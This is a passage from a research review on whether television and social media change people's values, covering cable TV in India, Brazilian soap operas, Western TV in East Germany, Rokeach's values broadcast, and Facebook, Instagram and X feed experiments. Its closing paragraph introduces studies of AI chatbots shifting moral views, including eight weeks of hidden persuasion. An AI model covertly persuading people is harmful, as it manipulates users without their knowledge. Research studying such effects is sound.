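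Iversen and Palmer-Jones gave the explanation in *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018), a later version of the re-analysis. Because a suspected dowry murder had been in the news in Tamil Nadu, the survey team had replaced the question with one about whether a husband may beat a wife who takes household money and misuses it. Leaving this question out reduced the effect of cable from 0.16 fewer situations (the 2009 estimate) to 0.11, which is not significant at the 5% level.

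Iversen and Palmer-Jones also counted the women who rejected beating in all six situations, and cable had no effect on their number. Women who accepted several reasons for beating may have dropped one. But if cable had changed a general standard about violence in marriage, we would expect more women to reject beating in every situation.

The results on autonomy held up better. After cable arrived, women took more part in decisions about large purchases and were less likely to need permission to go to the market or visit friends. They had no more say over their own healthcare. Iversen and Palmer-Jones tried to separate choices a woman makes for herself from those that help her run the household. Their index of personal choices rose after cable arrived if it used the question about needing permission to visit friends and family, but not if it used the question about who decides on such visits.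 Women's answers to these two questions often conflicted. Of those who said they needed no permission to visit, 35% also said that other people decided whether they could stay with family or friends.

The largest qualification is that cable reduced acceptance of beating mainly among women with some education. The number of situations in which they considered beating acceptable fell by 0.32. The reduction was only 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. The pattern for autonomy was similar.

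Women without schooling watched less television, but that explains only part of the difference. Among those with no set at home, 38% watched weekly in villages with cable, compared with 7% in villages without it, so cable did reach many of them. They may have found the serials harder to follow, or had less power at home to act on what they saw. It may also be that women who had been to school were better at guessing which answers an educated interviewer would approve of.

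The fall in pregnancies is poor evidence that women whose answers about beating changed were answering sincerely. In the 2014 re-analysis, the chance of being pregnant fell by 3.9 percentage points among women without schooling, whose answers did not change, and by 3.1 points among the other women. Neither fall was significant at the 5% level, but if the figures are roughly right, fertility fell at least as much among the women whose answers stayed the same.

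### Errors in the school records

The administrative data covered schools in 19 areas of Tamil Nadu from 2002 to 2007. Jensen and Oster found that enrolment rose with each year of cable, though *The Power of TV* called this evidence "suggestive" in its 2009 abstract. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found minor coding errors, which Jensen and Oster acknowledged.

The two teams also disagreed about how to treat villages where the schools reported no pupils from the age group in some years. Jensen and Oster treated these figures as missing because the children had probably moved to other schools, and left the villages out of a graph that showed enrolment rising over time. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted the figures as true zeros, the graph showed enrolment falling. The villages left out had worse school buildings, and only 2% had a school that taught in English, compared with 29% of the others.

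With the data rebuilt in this way, each year of cable was associated with about 4% more pupils, among both girls and boys. If enrolment had risen because families valued girls more, we would expect a larger increase for girls. Adjusting for building quality and teaching in English reduced the increase to almost nothing. But when the model included a separate trend for each area, enrolment still rose by 4 to 5% a year among children who started school a year later.

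The household survey's findings on enrolment also have problems. Iversen and Palmer-Jones could not reconstruct the village-level figures from the data on individual children. They also calculated that a survey with only 21 newly connected villages had little chance of detecting effects of a realistic size. A significant result from such a survey may be due to chance, and the estimate is likely to be too large. This also applies to the survey's findings on attitudes and births.

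### The reply and the rejoinder

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funded the re-analysis, published it with a reply from Jensen and Oster. They wrote that only one of 18 possible ways to build an index made the result insignificant. They seem to mean the autonomy index, because some of the 18 versions differ in how they treat answers with more than two options, and the questions about beating had only two. The count is a good defence of the autonomy result, which Iversen and Palmer-Jones had also found to be fairly robust, but it does not address the replaced question about money, which became known only later.

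Berk Özler, an economist writing in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, sided with Jensen and Oster. He called some of the changes to the indices arbitrary and objected that Iversen and Palmer-Jones had run 54 tests on subgroups without correcting for how many they ran. Even if cable had no effect in any subgroup, 54 tests would produce two or three statistically significant results by chance.

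That is a fair criticism of the finer subgroups, such as women without schooling who owned a television. It is less damaging to the main finding about education, because Jensen and Oster had already reported something similar. In their 2007 paper, they divided the women into halves by years of schooling. The number of situations in which women considered beating acceptable fell by 0.34 in the better-educated half and by a statistically insignificant 0.09 in the other. They thought the difference was hard to interpret and left it out of the 2009 article.

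Iversen and Palmer-Jones replied in a 2015 rejoinder and again in the 2018 article. They maintained that zero enrolment should count as zero and that school quality had distorted the results. They also defended splitting the indices into their components, since Jensen and Oster had done much the same in 2007 with useful results. By then communication between the teams had largely broken down, and Jensen and Oster declined to explain how they had constructed the village enrolment figures.

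### New values or news from the city?

Other research on Indian media is mixed. Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite a 2014 study by Ting, Ao and Lin, who used a wider set of measures and also concluded that television improved women's status in rural India, although they could not determine how quickly. In another study, a film made to inform poor villagers about a public jobs scheme changed their perceptions of the scheme but not their behaviour. In the mid-1980s the state broadcaster showed *Hum Log*, a soap opera meant to promote equality for women. It was very popular, but researchers who surveyed 1,170 people found that watching it had not made viewers more aware of women's issues.

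National trends do not suggest rapid change either. Between 1998–99 and 2005–06 the share of rural households with a television rose from 44 to 58%, yet acceptance of beating an unfaithful wife increased in all four states in Jensen and Oster's survey. The number of girls per 1,000 boys under seven fell from 927 in 2001 to 914 in 2011. These figures might have been worse without cable, and the spread of sex-selective abortion makes the sex ratio especially hard to interpret.

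Jensen and Oster suggested that television acts like a new group of acquaintances. In their model, a person's attitude is

y = αy₀ + (1 − α)y_TV

where y₀ is the attitude she grew up with, y_TV the one she sees on screen and α the weight she gives to her upbringing. The model predicts larger effects in villages that differ more from the serials. Son preference did fall by 21 percentage points in villages where it had been strong and by only 1 point elsewhere. But women in the most traditional villages also had the most to learn about how city families live, so we would expect the same pattern if cable had given them only information.

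A woman who sees daughters earning salaries may expect more support from a daughter of her own. She could then want a son less while caring just as much about security in old age, as Stigler and Becker would predict. Researchers who linked soap operas to lower birth rates in Brazil had the same difficulty telling new information from new values.

No one asked these women to rank their values, or tested whether they had become more egalitarian about anything other than women's position. The changes lasted for about a year, since villages that got cable by 2002 still had their gains in the 2003 survey. But new knowledge of city life, or of what city people approve of, explains the evidence at least as well as a change in values. The best-supported result, on autonomy, also depends on other people, because a woman who no longer needs permission to go to the market usually has a husband who has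 stopped requiring it. Only women were interviewed, so it is unclear whether the husbands had changed their minds or their wives had become harder to refuse.

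## Television in Brazil, East Germany and Washington State

Brazil's main television network took more than two decades to spread across the country. Researchers could therefore compare births before and after its arrival, and they could do so in far more places than in India. In East Germany, researchers could study people who had lived for 30 years with or without Western television. In Washington State, a team that included Milton Rokeach made a television programme designed to change how viewers ranked their values.

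### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The military government that took power in Brazil in 1964 wanted television to unify the country. It subsidised credit for buying sets and favoured one network, Rede Globo, which began broadcasting in 1965. The share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most Brazilians, rich and poor, watched Globo's evening soap opera, or *novela*. Fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9 over the same years. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal.

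Families in the novelas were small. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 novelas and found that 72% of the heroines aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. This was partly because a plot usually involved four or five families, and large ones would have meant too many characters. Some of the writers also opposed the military government and used their plots to criticise machismo and traditional values. The novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning.

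Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. It reached the most developed areas first, where women already had fewer children. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore compared births within each area before and after the signal arrived, adjusting for wealth and schooling. They used the ages of the children living with each woman in 1991 to work out when she had given birth. Births did not start to fall faster in an area before Globo arrived. Politicians had also given many broadcasting licences to allies as favours, which makes it less likely that the network simply followed changes in family life.

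The published article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), estimates that Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. This is comparable to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The draft had put the effect at 0.6 points. According to Conversable Economist, the signal accounts for about 7% of the overall decline in fertility.

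La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) report in the published version that the effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later childbearing years. In the draft, the chance of giving birth fell by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44, with no significant change among younger women. Women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. In India, by contrast, cable had changed attitudes to wife-beating mainly among women with some education. The novelas' everyday language and familiar settings may have made them easier for women with little schooling to follow.

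Television could have lowered births just by keeping people busy in the evening, so La Ferrara and colleagues looked for signs that the stories mattered. They checked school records from 366 areas for pupils who were mostly born in 1994. In 33% of the areas with Globo, at least one of the 20 most popular names belonged to a main character in that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% of the areas without it (four of 47). The second group is small, but the difference is large and remained after adjustment for wealth and schooling. It shows that parents paid attention to the characters, but choosing a name is easy and reveals little about how many children the parents want.

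Other evidence suggests that the stories themselves affected births. SBT, a rival network that relied heavily on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births, though its smaller audience would have made an effect harder to detect. Globo's effect was larger after novelas in which the heroine rose in society, and among women within four years of a heroine's age.

The census did not measure attitudes or values, so these results don't show that Brazilians' values changed, but Conversable Economist presents the study as an example of television altering social values. In a 1994 focus group, Brazilian women used pictures to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy. A viewer who concluded that a small family was a way out of poverty might have had fewer children while wanting the same things as before. The effect was larger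 after stories of social success, which fits this explanation well.

The timing does not suggest that novelas formed women's values in youth either. Among women aged 30 to 49, each year with Globo during their thirties lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 0.6 percentage points, twice the effect of a year with it during their teens. Inglehart's theory would predict the reverse if the novelas had worked by changing values. However, the effect may have been larger in their thirties simply because women remembered recent novelas better.

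### Western television in East Germany

Communist East Germany let most of its citizens watch television from capitalist West Germany because attempts to stop them had been very unpopular. But hills and distance kept the signal from reaching the north-eastern corner of the country and the area around Dresden, which East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". About a tenth of the population lived in these places. They owned televisions too, but could watch only the state's channels. Housing was so scarce that few people could have moved to get better reception.

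Western governments hoped their broadcasts would weaken communism. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this in *Opium for the Masses* with a survey from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. An official youth research institute had questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. They filled in unmarked forms in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which gave them more privacy than an interview. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched Western television, compared with 2% in the other districts surveyed.

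People who watched Western television supported the regime about as much as those who did not. But people unhappy with the regime may have been more eager to watch, which would hide any positive effect of watching. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used living outside the Dresden district as an instrumental variable. In the main estimates, watching raised agreement with three statements by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, or roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The statements were that the respondent believed in the Marxist-Leninist worldview, felt closely attached to East Germany, and thought political power was exercised in line with their own views.

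Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched Western television mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism more bearable. Viewers were also more satisfied with their options for recreation, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their attachment to West Germany fell slightly, if it changed at all, so they probably had not come to prefer the Western way of life.

Their behaviour fits this account. East Germans who applied to emigrate could lose their jobs or face prosecution, yet in 1988 there were 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents in the Dresden district, more than twice the average for the districts studied. Within the district, the rate was more than twice as high in counties with no Western television as in those with full or partial reception. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that all applicants had withdrawn their applications after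 residents illegally put up a satellite dish. But the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate.

Being content with a government is not a value. A belief in Marxism-Leninism comes closer, but it is hard to see how Western entertainment would have taught it. People who enjoyed their evenings more may have given friendlier answers to every question about their country. People around Dresden may also have resented missing what other East Germans could watch, and they did complain to the authorities about it. Part of the difference would then come from resentment in Dresden rather than from anything viewers elsewhere had seen. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later article in which Kern argued that Western television did not help bring about the protests of 1989 either.

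### What East Germans bought and believed after 1990

East Germans could not buy most of the goods they saw advertised until German reunification in 1990. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) compared what households later bought in areas with and without earlier access to Western television. They separated these areas using a model of signal strength, and used data from over 9,000 households in 1993 and nearly 12,000 in 1998.

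Households that had been able to watch Western television did not spend more in total, save less or borrow more, contrary to what theories that advertising creates a general appetite for consumption predict. But they divided their spending differently. For each extra minute a day that Western television had spent advertising a type of product in the 1980s, they spent about 1.5% more on it in 1993. Body care products, for example, had received almost three minutes of advertising a day, and spending on them was about 4.4% higher.

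The effect had almost vanished by 1998, when everyone in the east had been able to watch the same advertisements for years. Either the original viewers had lost their preference for these products or the others had caught up. Buying more shampoo is also weak evidence of new values, because Stigler and Becker would say that advertisements had persuaded people that shampoo would do more for them.

Viewers may have wanted more even though they did not spend more. *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations*, which uses the same natural experiment, found that people who watched television had higher material aspirations. Aspirations are closer to values than purchases are, but a person can wish for a better car without valuing wealth above friendship or honesty.

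Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that Western television had a longer-lasting effect on another belief. It made East Germans more inclined to think that success in life depends on effort rather than luck. She combined a survey from the late 1980s with interviews that followed the same people through the 1990s. The effect seems to have persisted for up to ten years after reunification, although people in areas with and without earlier access to Western television now had the same channels and lived in the same market economy.

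This is a belief about how the world works, and someone can hold it without caring much about success, but it could still affect values over time. Schwartz observed that people give more importance to values they can readily attain, so those who expect effort to lead to success might come to value achievement more. They might also become less willing to help the poor, if they blame poverty on laziness. Either change could happen without television promoting particular values.

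Hartmann's 2022 dissertation reports effects on two subjects closer to moral values. Western television reduced hostility to foreigners, apparently because it regularly showed programmes from abroad. Its reporting on pollution also made East Germans more concerned about the environment and affected their involvement in environmental groups. A rise in universalism, which includes concern for both people and nature, could explain both effects. But viewers could also have learned about pollution from the news and become familiar with foreigners from films, without a single change in values causing both effects.

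### A test of American values

Rokeach thought that his ranking of 18 values could change people's priorities as well as measure them. The method, called self-confrontation, shows people a contradiction among their own values and leaves them to resolve it. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes an attempt to use the method through television.

At 7:30 pm on 27 February 1979, the local stations of all three national networks showed the same half-hour programme in the Tri-Cities, a group of towns in eastern Washington State. Viewers did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers used Yakima, a similar city in the region, as a control and did not show the programme there. The presenters were Ed Asner, the star of a popular drama series, and Sandy Hill, who had hosted a national morning show.

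The programme was meant to change the importance viewers gave to freedom, equality and "a world of beauty". It connected equality with race and women's rights, and beauty with protecting the environment. Asner told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third out of 18 values and equality only twelfth. He asked whether this meant Americans cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited viewers to compare their rankings with the national one.

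Suppose a viewer ranks freedom second and equality eleventh, but thinks of herself as fair. She could reject Asner's interpretation, admit that she cares mostly about herself, or decide that equality matters more to her than she had realised and move it up to sixth. If she moved it, the values that were sixth to tenth would each drop a place, so her stated priorities would have changed. The method works only if enough people choose this third option.

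Telephone operators called 1,699 viewers just after the broadcast. In the following weeks, they received letters asking them to support a theatre group for Black children, women's sport at Washington State University, and a campaign for a state law on drinks containers. The researchers had coordinated the letters, but the viewers had no reason to connect them with the programme, so they were less likely to donate just to please the researchers.

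The viewers' priorities shifted in the direction the programme was designed to encourage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experiment leaves no doubt about television's power to influence moral values* reports that people who watched without interruption responded much more favourably to the letters and gave more money than those who did not. Ball-Rokeach and colleagues concluded that a single half-hour programme could influence beliefs and behaviour for at least several weeks or months. They considered not publishing the result because they worried that politicians or advertisers might use the method for their own ends.

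### Who chose to watch

The newspaper's headline overstates the evidence, because people in the Tri-Cities chose whether to watch. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 residents would give to such causes anyway, and that 60 of them are among the 250 who watch a programme about values. Then 24% of viewers donate (60 / 250), compared with about 5% of non-viewers (40 / 750), even if the programme changes nobody's mind.

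Showing the programme on all three networks reduced this problem, since people who usually watched one of them would see it unless they switched off. Comparing people who watched all of it with those who were interrupted also helps a little, because an interruption such as a phone call is closer to chance than a decision not to watch. But some of the interrupted viewers may have stopped watching because they were bored, and parents of small children may have had more interruptions and less money to give.

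Comparing the Tri-Cities as a whole with Yakima avoids the problem, because the figures for each city include people who chose not to watch. In the example, 10% of all residents would donate in both places if the programme had no effect. But there was only one pair of cities, so even if the programme did nothing, the Tri-Cities would have had about an even chance of coming out ahead. Paluck's Rwandan experiment had six randomised pairs.

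The telephone calls could also have added to the effect. Someone who has just told an interviewer that equality is important may feel obliged to act accordingly when a letter arrives. In that case, the donations would reflect both the programme and the call.

### Which study comes closest to showing changed values?

The Great American Values Test was the only one of these studies that measured how people ranked their values and then whether they gave money to causes that reflected the new ranking. The donations were private, whereas the women in Jensen and Oster's survey answered an interviewer face to face.

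A change in perceived norms also explains the result less easily. Viewers learned that most Americans ranked equality low, so those who wanted to fit in should have moved it down, but viewers moved it up. However, Asner's questions made clear that he thought less of people who ranked equality low, and some viewers may have wanted the approval of a television star or of the educated people he seemed to speak for.

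The programme did not make it easier to support equality or teach viewers a better way to achieve their existing aims, so Stigler and Becker's theory does not easily explain the change. They could reply that viewers had always wanted to be fair and had only learned that they were falling short. But a viewer who gives equality a higher priority for that reason has still changed her values as Rokeach and Schwartz define them.

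The Washington study has much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of Brazil and East Germany. La Ferrara and colleagues could follow thousands of areas before and after Globo arrived, and East Germans had little control over where the Western signal reached. But births, spending and support for the regime can all change without any change in values. Hennighausen's result lasted longer than the Washington result is known to have lasted, but it concerns a belief about success rather than a value.

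Unlike a novela, the programme was also designed to make viewers examine their own values and consider whether they were ashamed of them. The Washington experiment therefore suggests that a programme designed to change value priorities can do so for some weeks or months, but it gives little idea of what years of ordinary viewing do. Giving Rokeach's list to young people in Dresden and Leipzig would have been more informative, since the two groups had grown up with different television and had not chosen which channels they could receive.

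## Social media: experiments that switched off or reordered the feed

Researchers can run experiments on individual social media users because each has a separate account and feed, the stream of posts that appears when they open the app. Nobody could have switched off Western television in the same way for one randomly chosen flat in Leipzig. In one design, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks. In the other, users stay but researchers change which posts they see first. Platforms usually leave that choice to an algorithm, which tends to favour posts that attract likes, comments and shares.

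Most of these experiments took place in the United States around elections and measured political attitudes. One common outcome is affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. Another is issue polarization, or how far apart the two sides are on policy.

### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, then had a random subset deactivate them. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized and reported higher well-being.

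Participants who had given up Facebook also used it much less after the experiment ended, and asked for less money to give it up again. This looks like a change in what they wanted. Stigler and Becker would say instead that the participants had learned what life without Facebook was like, or had lost some of the habit that made it enjoyable.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one, so the comparison is between five weeks without the platform and five weeks with it. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research but could not block publication. Allcott, Gentzkow and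 Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report how the same experiment affected people's mood.

| Effect of leaving, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (not significant) | close to zero |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (not significant) | −0.030 (not significant) |
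| Emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, as would be expected after they lost a place to do so. They were as likely to vote as before. The small effect on knowledge combines two larger ones. People who left Facebook were about 0.1 standard deviations worse at recognising recent news, but they may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, with similar results to the American ones for news knowledge and well-being.

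In the two American experiments, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations in 2018, but the 2020 results rule out an effect as large as 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one platform made little difference in 2020 because people were hearing about politics from so many other sources. The two experiments also asked about different issues.

Neither experiment reports an effect on value priorities. The closest measure in the 2020 study is its index of issue polarization, which included opinions on racial justice and gender relations. But the index measured how strongly people sided with their own party, so it could easily miss a change that affected everyone. Suppose leaving Facebook made all users equally more supportive of equality for women. Democrats would move closer to their party's position and Republicans would move away from theirs. With equal numbers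 of both, the average change in the index would be zero.

People who left also didn't give up social media altogether. Those who left Instagram spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, half the time that the comparison group spent on the Instagram app. The volunteers were also unusual. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample.

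### Chronological feeds and like-minded friends

Other teams working with Meta in 2020 left people on the platforms and changed their feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abusive language. The new feed did not significantly change their political knowledge or either kind of polarization.

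In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the popular theory that people become extreme because they hear only from those who agree with them. For three months, they moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared users' politics lower in those users' feeds. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. Among 23,377 users, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. However, most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, so the experiment did not test what happens when people hear much more from their opponents. News and explicitly political posts each made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw to begin with.

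A third team removed all reshared posts. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that this reduced the political news people saw but did not change polarization or support for political violence. Support for violence is the closest thing to a moral attitude in these studies, since it concerns what people may do to one another. Iyer also quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who found the research rigorous but thought Meta had influenced which questions the teams asked.

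Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is precise for a field experiment, but a year of Superman broadcasts changed support for civil rights by only 0.17. The experiment could have failed to detect a change of 0.1 in three months, which would matter a great deal if it continued at that rate.

### Hostile posts on X

Two newer experiments studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Both found that the order of posts can affect attitudes.

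In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only people's exposure to posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the feed to a language model, which scored every political post on eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days with the feed unchanged, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 a day for another, in both cases for a week. Each group had its own control group.

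The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise enough that either effect could be close to zero, but they are similar in size and opposite in direction, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Participants did not significantly change how often they liked, reshared or posted.

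Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The comparison would mean more if they had shown that the change lasted, but they did not survey participants again weeks later, and differences in anger and sadness appeared only in answers given while people were using X. They looked for support for undemocratic practices in the posts, but the survey results they report cover only emotions and feelings towards the other party. The experiment therefore does not show whether the change in the feed affected how much anyone valued democracy.

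### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm as it ran in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm as well as stopping.

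People who stopped using it did not change their political views, just as in the Meta experiment. Those who started became more conservative on several topics:

- they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- they were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
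- they were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

All the questions on policy and current events together shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed, and fewer from news organisations. Users who started on the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and would still have seen their posts if they had gone back to the chronological feed. This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect in either experiment, since people had already chosen whom to follow while it was on. But the users who had picked the chronological feed before the experiment were a small group, about 1,200 people, and they may have differed from other users in ways the survey did not capture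 and been more easily influenced.

The effect is better evidence of persuasion on current events than of new values. Ranking policy areas resembles ranking values, but someone who sees many posts about crime may call it urgent without caring more about security than before. Inglehart's question about rising prices has the same problem. The survey did not include questions about tradition and conformity, which should also have gained weight if users had come to value security more. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and independents, who were already more inclined to believe conservative posts.

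### Learning to express outrage

Researchers have also studied whether social media changes how people talk about right and wrong. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognise moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They defined moral outrage as anger or disgust at something the writer considers wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day.

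These data alone can't establish cause and effect, because a two-day scandal could bring more likes on Monday and more outrage on Tuesday. The result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, but they also ran two experiments, with 120 people each, to test for cause and effect. Participants scrolled through tweets from an imaginary network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Those who had seen a feed full of outrage usually began with an outraged tweet. When outrage earned more likes, people chose it more and more often.

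People learned to post neutral tweets at least as quickly as outraged ones when the neutral tweets earned the likes. They were learning to please an audience, as the instructions had told them to. This is consistent with Stigler and Becker's account, since likes are a reward and people produce more of whatever earns it. Brady and colleagues note that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion. A user could post angrier tweets every month without feeling angrier or condemning anything she used to accept.

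Readers, however, may overestimate the anger behind political posts. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes a study in which researchers contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. The researchers later showed the tweets to 650 other people, who on average thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers reported. They judged the writers' happiness more accurately. The study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023), also found that people who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more.

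In another experiment, participants saw either an artificial feed with many outraged tweets or a more neutral one. Those who saw the outraged feed thought that users in general were angrier and judged new outraged tweets more appropriate for the platform. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*," found that some observations had accidentally been entered twice in three of the five studies, but correcting the error did not change the results.

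A perceived norm changed here, as it did among listeners to *New Dawn* in Rwanda. On Twitter the impression was partly false, but people who conform to it could make it true, since each angry tweet is evidence to the next reader that anger is normal. It is unknown whether the anger then becomes sincere. Five weeks without Facebook did not significantly change how polarized people thought the country was, so such impressions may be slow to fade, or people may also get them from television and other platforms.

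### What a few weeks without a platform cannot reveal

The experiments are good evidence against the strong claim that social media keeps people hostile day by day and that they would calm down if they stopped using it. But many worries about social media are about slower changes, which these experiments could hardly detect.

Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite in the 2020 election study. Facebook cannot have caused all of that growth, which began decades before the company existed. If Facebook were now causing the whole yearly increase, spread evenly across the weeks, someone who left for five weeks would avoid 0.021 × 5/52, or about 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment, with nearly 20,000 people, could reliably detect only effects about 15 times as large,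 so it would have found no significant change even if Facebook were causing the whole increase.

Leaving a platform might also not undo the effects of having used it. All the participants were adults, and most had presumably used the platforms for years. If researchers in 1955 had paid Germans in their twenties to give up their radios for six weeks and then asked them about Jews, they would probably have found no change, even if Nazi propaganda had affected those people as children. Inglehart's theory predicts the largest effects on people who grow up with a medium, and they have no values from before it to return to. Testing this would require a comparison like the one in the Superman study, between age groups in places where a platform arrived early and late.

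The other problem is that an experiment on individuals leaves everyone else online. In a simple model, a person's attitude is

y = a + b × (own use) + c × (share of other people who use it)

where a is what the attitude would be if nobody used the platform. Taking away one person's account reveals b. If the whole society gave up the platform, attitudes would change by b + c. Suppose that social media makes people 10 degrees colder towards the other party, one degree through what they read themselves and nine because politicians, journalists and friends have all become more aggressive. People who leave still vote for those politicians and eat dinner with those friends. The experiment would find an effect of one degree, and a headline might report that social media hardly matters.

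Guess and colleagues' experiment had a version of this problem. Participants got a chronological feed, but, as Iyer notes, their friends did not, so the algorithm still affected what those friends saw and passed on. The effect c could be small, or even have the opposite sign to b. An experiment on individuals can't measure c, however many people take part.

### When whole regions went online

The spread of fast mobile internet lets researchers compare whole populations. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary use of social media.

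As coverage expanded in a region, approval of the government fell there compared with other regions. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and broadcasters. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not benefit.

Because neighbours gained access together, the estimates include some of the social effects that experiments on individuals leave out. They miss changes that reached all regions at once, such as a new style of national politics. The study also can't separate the effects of social media from those of everything else people do with a fast phone connection, and regions may have got coverage while they were changing in other ways.

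Confidence in a government is an attitude, and much of the change in it seems to have come from new information. Where 3G was available, people's perceptions of corruption responded more strongly to actual scandals, including the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth. Someone who had always thought bribery was wrong could read about a minister's hidden bank account and stop supporting the government without changing her standards.

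## AI chatbots: the first experiments on moral judgements and values

Unlike a social media feed, which shows people posts that other users wrote for a wide audience, a chatbot replies to one person and can answer her objections for as long as she wants. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether such conversations change people's moral views, and the main experiments date from 2026. Two found changes that were still present after two weeks. In a third, the change disappeared within minutes, and in a fourth, eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed opinions.

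### Making moral verdicts stricter or more lenient

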